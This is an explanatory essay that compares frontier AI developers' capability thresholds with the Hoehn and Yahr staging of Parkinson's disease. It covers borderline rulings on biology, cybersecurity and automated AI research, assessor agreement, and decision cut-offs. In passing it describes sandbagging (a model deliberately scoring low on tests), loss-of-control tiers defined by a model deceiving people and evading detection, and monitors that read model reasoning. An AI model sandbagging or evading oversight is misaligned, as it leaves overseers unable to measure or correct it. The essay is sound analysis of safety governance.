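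Anthropic explains that it couldn't specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and expected to do so as it learned more. By 2026 it had concluded that the higher levels would require measures no company could take alone. It could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It now also considers fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid.

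This explanation is convincing about the details but less so about what should happen in the meantime. A developer that can't describe the right safeguards can still commit to stopping until it can. OpenAI did this for its Critical level, committing to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current plans for itself, although OpenAI also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra.

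Google DeepMind takes a middle course, recommending a level of security for each Critical Capability Level in advance but possibly waiting to choose the specific measures until a model reaches that level. It recommends the highest security for fully automated research. It also says that the strictest security will work only if the whole industry adopts it. Anthropic makes a similar argument for separating its own plans from its recommendations.

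### What the law requires

Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but governments now require some of this work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice sets out how they can comply, including by writing a framework.

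These rules don't impose one common set of levels, so developers still largely choose their own. They may also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic deals with legal requirements that go beyond its policy in other documents. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May for the California and EU rules and described the original as "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the original a year earlier.

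## What happens when a model comes close to a threshold?

A framework is easy to apply while a model is far below a threshold. The difficult decisions so far have been about models that might have reached one. Anthropic faced such a decision over biological weapons in 2025, OpenAI faced one over hacking in August 2026, and Anthropic faced another over automated AI research later that year.

When a model comes close to a threshold, the developer's response depends on the evidence it demands. Suppose two companies test the same model, and both put the chance that it has crossed the threshold at 30%. A company that waits for proof of danger releases the model as usual, while one that requires proof that the model is below the threshold adds safeguards, because it can't show this. A developer can also act before any model has crossed the threshold, because it expects a future one to do so.

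### Biology: safeguards without a finding

The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that its models could "significantly help" such people, which is the matching threshold in its current policy, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out.

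Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. It can't argue strongly that the risk is high either, because a model might answer every written question correctly while a novice who follows its advice still fails in the laboratory. A quick knowledge test is most informative when a model fails it, and once every new model passes, the test can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

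The obvious next step is to watch people do practical work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, but the results remained ambiguous.

Even a well-run trial can be hard to interpret. In an invented example, 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with a model's help. Six of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. The observed success rate is twice as high with the model, but with so few people, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 40.

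Anthropic attributes the ambiguity mainly to how long studies take, since more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. This delay weakens evidence that models are safe more than evidence that they are dangerous. If novices did much better with the older model, the newer ones probably help at least as much, so the finding still matters. If they did no better, the result applies only to a model the company has already replaced.

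By September 2026, Anthropic had assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 and judged that it met the first weapons threshold. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model didn't meet the second, which covers new kinds of weapons.

The evidence on that second threshold shows how hard it is to decide from test results whether a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the next model, Mythos 5.2, to write reports on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic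 found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agrees that the model hadn't reached the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what higher number would have changed the answer. The criticism is fair, because the graders' estimate rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a further rise to 25 days would matter or whether the answer depends on feasibility instead.

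Anthropic has also recorded a high score without treating it as a crossing. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse requests scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the four in its main policy. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. In biology, overly easy tests had instead been a reason to stop claiming that the risk was low. Both inferences are sound, but a developer that can't tell whether the risk is high or low still has to decide what to do.

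### Cybersecurity: a level OpenAI couldn't rule out

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can break into many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Testing either ability directly would mean letting a model attack systems that people depend on, so OpenAI has to infer from safer tests whether the model has reached the threshold.

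On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. The tests showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, though the announcement included no scores. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The company then tightened its controls on Astra before finishing its assessment:

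- It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, even during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity.
- It strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and expanded its tests of the safeguards.
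- It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

OpenAI's framework has only two levels, but this response fell between them. At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in August it stopped only the work that did not meet the new controls. "Cannot rule out" therefore worked much like Stage 2.5 on the modified Hoehn and Yahr scale, which is between intact balance and clear loss of balance.

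OpenAI called its tests preliminary and was still assessing the model when it made the announcement. It had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it described how it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

OpenAI moved from first results to public warning in days, whereas Anthropic's evidence on biology stayed unclear after a long trial. Much of this difference probably comes from how quickly each subject can be tested. A tester can run an attack program against a copy of a system and see at once whether it works, but a laboratory experiment can go no faster than the biological processes it studies. Fast tests still leave uncertainty, because they show what Astra can do in a test environment, while the threshold concerns many well-defended systems in the real world.

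### AI research: what counts as a doubling?

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the pace of progress. Having a number ought to make the threshold easier to apply. Zinner points out that Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help. Zinner also notes that Anthropic can either "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

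The number 2 is exact, but the company has to judge what the normal pace of progress was, how fast progress is now, what caused the change and where it is heading.

Doubling the pace of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which reviewed the company's data, treated this as very loose evidence.

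Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why even a real speedup of this size might only double overall progress. In the earlier example, where computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, doubling the pace of progress requires an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, efficiency must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

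Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster work doesn't bring proportionally faster discoveries. In Cotra's simple model, discoveries increase with the square root of labour, so finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Her own range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but it explains how the staff's figure of 12 and an overall pace of 2 could both be roughly right.

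### The estimates approach 2

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research as very low. Its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains.

METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. It found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person makes up 6% of the sample. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the low estimate because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

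That overlooked possibility soon became the main question. In April, Anthropic found that its models were improving faster than the earlier trend, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where the change began. Most of that range is above 2. But Anthropic judged that it hadn't crossed the threshold, because it credited the gain to human research rather than to AI, according to *Overview*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

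Anthropic's next assessment, published in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), used a newly revised version of the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had by then developed a more capable model, called Model 2, which it didn't plan to release. Anthropic said its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but it now considered AI a key factor in keeping progress fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic judged the threshold unmet, but with less confidence than before.

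The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR saw this version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

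In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

### How far apart are 1.97 and 2?

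At a pace of 2, a company makes two years of normal progress in one year. At 1.97, it makes about 11 days less normal progress (0.03 × 365), which it would make up in less than six days at that pace. In the earlier example, a pace of 2 corresponds to an 81-fold gain and a pace of 1.97 to a 76-fold gain.

The uncertainty in the measurements is far larger. METR's other November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at the pace itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, but didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

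METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The table shows the analysis's results beside two earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, collected in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Estimated pace (earlier pace = 1) | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
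| About 1.7 | System card for a Claude Haiku model |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis, including unreleased Anthropic models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's results under other reasonable assumptions |
| 1.4 | METR's result with models from all developers |

The ends of the interval, 1.5 and 2.8, differ by about 475 days of normal progress per year, more than forty times the gap between 1.97 and 2. The interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models to include. The 1.97 came from a different indicator and an earlier date, so METR's interval isn't a margin of error for it. But an index this imprecise can't show whether the company is above or below 2.

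METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than those of its competitors.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, the cause is no longer the obstacle it was in April, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of a doubling.

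Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it didn't want to help other developers go faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, though. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

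### Not met on 9 November, met on 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner tracked the changes between versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

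On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a new version of the filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

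Both statements can be true because the system card covers one existing model, while the filing covers the company's pace of progress, including progress it expects but hasn't yet seen. Suppose progress has been running at 1.9 times the normal pace, and Anthropic expects its next models to raise that to 2.3. Anthropic would then expect a doubling without having observed one, and the policy counts either. The two documents would conflict if the system card had also covered the company's research as a whole.

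The other way to meet the threshold is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to this. METR (2026), which assessed an early version in September, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

Acting on expectations keeps a company from deciding too late. Test scores measure models that researchers have already built, so by the time the trend in scores bends, the faster research has been under way for a while. Anthropic's admission of 2 November shows that this delay is a practical concern.

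But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The evidence that METR couldn't publish also included forecasts for future models.

The consequences are less clear than in the other two cases. In the filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" plan for this situation, under which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. But its promises to delay development and its requirement for outside review apply to *models* that have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it and no current model has, it isn't obvious whether those commitments apply.

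### How far do the assessors agree?

The judgements on AI research look contradictory until we compare what each assessor was judging.

| Assessor | Subject | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Models it had by 15 July | Not met |
| METR, 5 November | Models Anthropic had by 15 July | Plausibly met, though most researchers leaned towards "not met" |
| Cotra, 6 November | Anthropic's progress, from METR's public report | Already met |
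| Anthropic, 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Not met, but uncertain |
| Anthropic, 10 November | Expected models and overall pace | Met |
| Mowshowitz, 11 November | Mythos 5.2 | Disputes Anthropic's "not met" |

Only in the first two rows did different organisations judge the same models on the same date with access to the private evidence. Most of the researchers would have agreed on "not met" if forced to answer yes or no. The disagreement was about how close the call was and how Anthropic should have described it to the public, and a yes-or-no record would leave that out. Cotra also works at METR, but she didn't take part in the project or see the private evidence, so her view isn't a second rating of the same material.

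Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the choice of baseline, which could lead two assessors who accept every score to different answers. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on average from March 2024 to October 2025 and gain 19 now. The current pace is 1.9 times that average. If the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was 12 points a year, the current pace is only about 1.6 times that. The policy requires a doubling by either standard.

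These judgements also weren't independent. When two neurologists test a scale's reliability, each should examine the patient without knowing the other's answer. METR had read Anthropic's conclusion and relied on Anthropic's data, so their agreement that the risk was low doesn't show that two teams working separately would have reached the same conclusion. The agreement is still reassuring, because METR was free to disagree and had sharply criticised the February report.

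To find out, several assessors would have to judge the same models separately, and the set would need to include enough close cases. Suppose two assessors judge 20 models, and each decides that a different two have crossed a threshold. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%, because most of the models are nowhere near the threshold, but they disagree about every model that either of them judged to have crossed it. Their kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

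## Which of the scale's faults do capability levels share?

Even if every assessor agreed on a model's level, the level could leave out something important. Two neurologists may correctly put a patient at Stage 2 and still not know that she is too depressed to leave the house, because Hoehn and Yahr did not include depression when they defined the stages. AI developers can make similar omissions when they define capability levels.

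### Dangers outside the framework

Persuasion is the closest parallel in AI to the non-motor symptoms that the Hoehn and Yahr stages leave out. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. That is true of the framework, but according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company still addresses the problem through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Even so, a model can become much more persuasive without any change in its capability level.

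OpenAI keeps the scope narrow because it reserves the framework for severe harm, so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size. It also thinks many problems with persuasion need solutions across society. In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI adds that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand.

The last reason is the strongest, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, on its targets and on how many people pass the messages on, and a developer can't observe any of this by testing a model alone. A test could still show whether a new model writes more persuasive messages than the last one, which would help the people doing the monitoring. Google DeepMind has written a threshold for harmful manipulation, but applying one is harder, as Anthropic found when its manipulation test of Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.

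OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. It covers manipulation again but defines no tiers for it, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". Hacking, weapons and loss of control have three tiers each. The framework also counts smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths. An attack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would qualify, but would fall well short of the thousands of casualties that the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm.

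*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, checks coverage more broadly. It scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The paper also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best developer on every criterion.

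| What the criteria cover | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most of the criteria concern other things, so the overall scores are weak evidence about missing dangers. The scores for commitments to look for previously unknown risks are more relevant, and most developers' were near zero. Their frameworks mainly cover dangers chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking. A developer that tests only for listed dangers is unlikely to discover that its list is too short, just as a clinic that records only the Hoehn and Yahr stage won't find out how many of its patients are depressed.

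Every developer also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer left out a danger because it is too small to matter or because nobody has examined it closely.

These scores measure written commitments, not what the companies do. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and on a benchmark that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped develop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some of the frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

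The law may give developers another reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so every extra commitment is a possible liability. The law can't fully explain the narrow scope, since OpenAI dropped persuasion months before it took effect.

### How much can two models at High differ?

Like Stage 2, OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers a wide range. OpenAI put both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes results for both models from two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular.

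| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| AISI: reached step 21 of 23 on a network with extra security | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI: expert-level hacking challenges | 85% | 95% |
| Irregular: found and exploited unknown flaws in current products | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |
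| Irregular: long attack scenarios | About 25% | 28% |

On the 32-step attack, Sol succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-5.5. With ten attempts each, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Sol also did better on every other test in the table, though sometimes only slightly, and Irregular judged Sol's hacking ability to be equal to GPT-5.5's or a little stronger. The two models are therefore close on some tasks and probably far apart on others, but a reader can't tell which tasks those are from the "High" rating.

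The High level also includes weaker models. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, although it scored below GPT-5.5 on the company's own hacking challenges.

A wide level is most dangerous if the developer bases its safeguards on the level alone, because safeguards that are strong enough for Luna might be too weak for Sol. OpenAI avoided this by adapting the safeguards to each model. It reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. It made this change within the High level, so the test results must have influenced the safeguards as well as the rating. The system card includes those results, but a news report may give only the rating.

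The line between High and Critical does seem to separate models that differ greatly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a possibility the company had been unable to rule out in August. Astra was the first model to receive that rating. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on a better-protected simulated network, in which the testers hadn't deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models, which OpenAI rates Critical, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

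OpenAI has no level above Critical. A future model could be far better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra and still have the same rating. AISI's test wouldn't separate them either, because GPT-6.2 Astra already solves it every time.

### What one threshold joins together

A capability threshold can combine different kinds of facts, as a Hoehn and Yahr stage combines impairment and disability. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, has four parts.

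| Part | What the threshold requires | What a developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model gives meaningful help | How good its advice is |
| User | The person helped is a novice | What such people can and can't do in a laboratory |
| Baseline | The help goes beyond unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | How far the same person would have got with those tools |
| Harm | The person can create a known biological or chemical threat | Which steps stand between good advice and a working weapon |

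Only the first part is about the model alone, and OpenAI's four automated tests for this threshold concentrate on it. They compare the model's score on questions about laboratory work with a standard based on experts' answers, so none of them involves a novice.

| Questions about | Threshold score | Best GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 43.5% |
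| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The best model passed the threshold score on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High. OpenAI takes these scores as evidence that the models could help novices make weapons because it hypothesises that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles novices face. If the main obstacle is something else, such as obtaining the materials, the scores overstate the models' danger. OpenAI recognises that laboratory studies of how much models help people may change its conclusion.

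Whether a model reaches a capability level can also depend on who is assumed to be using it. The Preparedness Framework's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify a user. The matching tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes almost the same abilities, but requires that they give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Suppose a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but each attack needs $2 million of computing power. The model could count as High and still miss the matching tier, because few small organisations could afford to use it. If the price fell to $2,000, the model could reach that tier without any change in its abilities.

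Some thresholds can instead be met in more than one way. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process once someone connects it to suitable equipment. A developer might check who its users are to guard against the first danger, and control which laboratory machines the model can operate to guard against the second. The rating alone doesn't show which protection the model needs.

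This wording does avoid the kind of conflict that arose when the teacher's worsening tremor made her fit both Stage 2 and Stage 4, because the "or" means that meeting either alternative is enough.

Developers also have a better reason than Hoehn and Yahr had for mixing different kinds of facts. A threshold defined purely by ability, such as a score of 90% on a virology test, would be much easier to apply, but it might require expensive safeguards for a model that gives no practical help to anyone. A company that wants to prevent harm has to consider who might use the model and what they could do with it. A threshold can therefore justifiably combine these facts with ability, as long as the developer has evidence about each part.

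### One rating or several?

The Hoehn and Yahr scale puts several measures under one label, as Anthropic's early safety levels did. OpenAI rates each capability area separately. The table shows its ratings for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. The GPT-6.2 ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
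|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

If OpenAI gave each model one overall level, equal to its highest rating, both GPT-6.2 models would be Critical. Readers couldn't tell from this that both had reached Critical in hacking but not in biology, or that only Astra had reached High in self-improvement.

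So far, the separate ratings have made less practical difference than they might. Astra's High rating in self-improvement adds no new safeguard under the framework, because its High rating in biology already requires the same standard of security. The models in the table can also be ranked in a single order, since each is rated at least as high in every area as the one above it. Separate ratings will matter more when one model is ahead in biology and another in hacking, because a single ranking could not describe both.

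Separate ratings for each area don't show differences within an area, though. Biology and chemistry share one rating, which OpenAI bases on its biology tests because biological weapons could do more damage. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but average at biology could get too low a rating. Cybersecurity also covers several skills. In another set of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% on simulated network attacks, 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, and only 56% on avoiding detection.

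OpenAI sometimes assumes that these skills rise together. To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, it tested whether Sol could attack widely used, well-protected software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in a standard setup. OpenAI then ruled out the Critical level for Terra and Luna too, because they are smaller and did worse on simpler hacking tests. This is a reasonable shortcut, but a smaller model isn't always worse at everything. Terra scored highest of the three on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge once OpenAI allowed for refusals, although the difference may be noise.

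The tiers for loss of control in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework come closest to repeating Hoehn and Yahr's design. They combine how independently a model works, how well it can deceive people and whether it might act without permission. A Tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. A model that matches an expert on these tasks but is easy to detect doesn't clearly belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI describes most of this part of the scale as exploratory and says it may change a lot.

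### Tested with or without safeguards

The accountant in the earlier example is at Stage 4 before her morning tablet and at Stage 2 an hour and a half later. A model's results can change just as much with test conditions.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on the 60 questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, the model scored 65%, but it had refused to answer some of them fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 83.8%. The threshold is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The true score is probably between the two, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried.

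Extra training can also raise a score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, while a version OpenAI built from it for security work scored 39.5%. OpenAI has no threshold score for this test, but if it had set one at 30%, only the security version would have reached it.

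The user's permissions also affect what a model will do. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), if someone with an ordinary account asks GPT-5.5 to attack a vulnerable website, the model refuses or suggests how to repair the site. Researchers in OpenAI's programme for trusted security experts can get a technical description of the attack and sample malware.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides the clearest comparison. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the same underlying model with several sets of safeguards. One test asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. With the biology filters turned off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time, even without the filters. Versions with the full public safeguards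 refused throughout. Testing only those versions would have shown that the safeguards worked, but not how much the model could do without them.

When a patient's condition varied, Hoehn recorded the best and worst stages together. OpenAI's original framework similarly gave each model one risk level before safeguards and another after them. The current framework rates a model's ability with its refusals largely removed, and assesses the safeguards in a separate report. A capability level is therefore like a stage a doctor records before the patient takes her medication. GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and few restrictions, rather than what it will do for an ordinary user.

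Developers also have to estimate what they don't observe, whereas the neurologists' rule was to "rate what you see" rather than guess. A developer who followed that rule would have given GPT-5.4 the lower score, 65%, which could be falsely reassuring because an attacker might get past the refusals.

The problem is harder if a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework requires testers either to overcome the sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. That estimate depends on the kind of judgement the neurologists wanted to avoid, so two careful teams could put the same model at different levels.

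A model's score can depend on how long it works, even when it is trying its best. OpenAI now reports many scores as a curve of performance against reasoning time, and on ExploitGym it tested models with time limits of both two and six hours. A neurologist can see the accountant at her best by waiting until half past eight, but a developer has no equivalent time to test a model, because one that fails after six hours might succeed after sixty, or with a tool that nobody has written yet.

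## Where does the comparison break?

Unlike a Hoehn and Yahr stage, which describes a patient, a capability threshold is meant to trigger action, so a developer needs a different rule for borderline cases.

### How sure does a developer need to be?

A doctor who thinks a patient's balance is 70% likely to be intact should record Stage 2, the more probable answer. A developer that sees a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold can't just choose the more probable answer, because one possible mistake may be far worse than the other.

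Call the cost of a false alarm *F*. This is what the developer and its users lose if it restricts a model that hasn't crossed the threshold. Call the cost of a miss *M*. This is the net loss from leaving safeguards off a model that has crossed it. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, the expected loss from adding safeguards is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected loss from leaving them off is *pM*. The developer should add safeguards when

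*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, and so

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. A developer who accepts that ratio should add safeguards to a model that has a 6% chance of having crossed the threshold, even though it probably hasn't.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Add safeguards above |
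|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |

A developer that waits until a model has more likely than not crossed the threshold is treating the two mistakes as equally costly.

The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the same cut-off. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives two cut-offs for doctors who can also order another test. If the probability of disease is below the lower cut-off, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the upper one, she should treat without testing. She should test only in between, where the result could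 change her decision and justifies the risk of the test.

Uneven steps between levels don't matter for a trigger of this kind, but the line has to be well placed, and where it should go depends on consequences that the scale doesn't measure.

Nobody knows those values precisely, and the formula is easy to misuse. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors haven't used the model widely, partly because its cut-offs seemed implausibly far from what they do in practice. They also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm of leaving it untreated. AI developers could easily make this mistake, because they often mention the harm a model might cause when they define their thresholds. Suppose a model that has crossed the capability threshold would add a 1% chance of a disaster with a harm of 1,900, which makes *M* 19. At a 30% chance that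 the model has crossed, the developer should act. If the developer also multiplies the 30% by the 1% chance of disaster, which *M* already includes, it gets 0.3% and does nothing.

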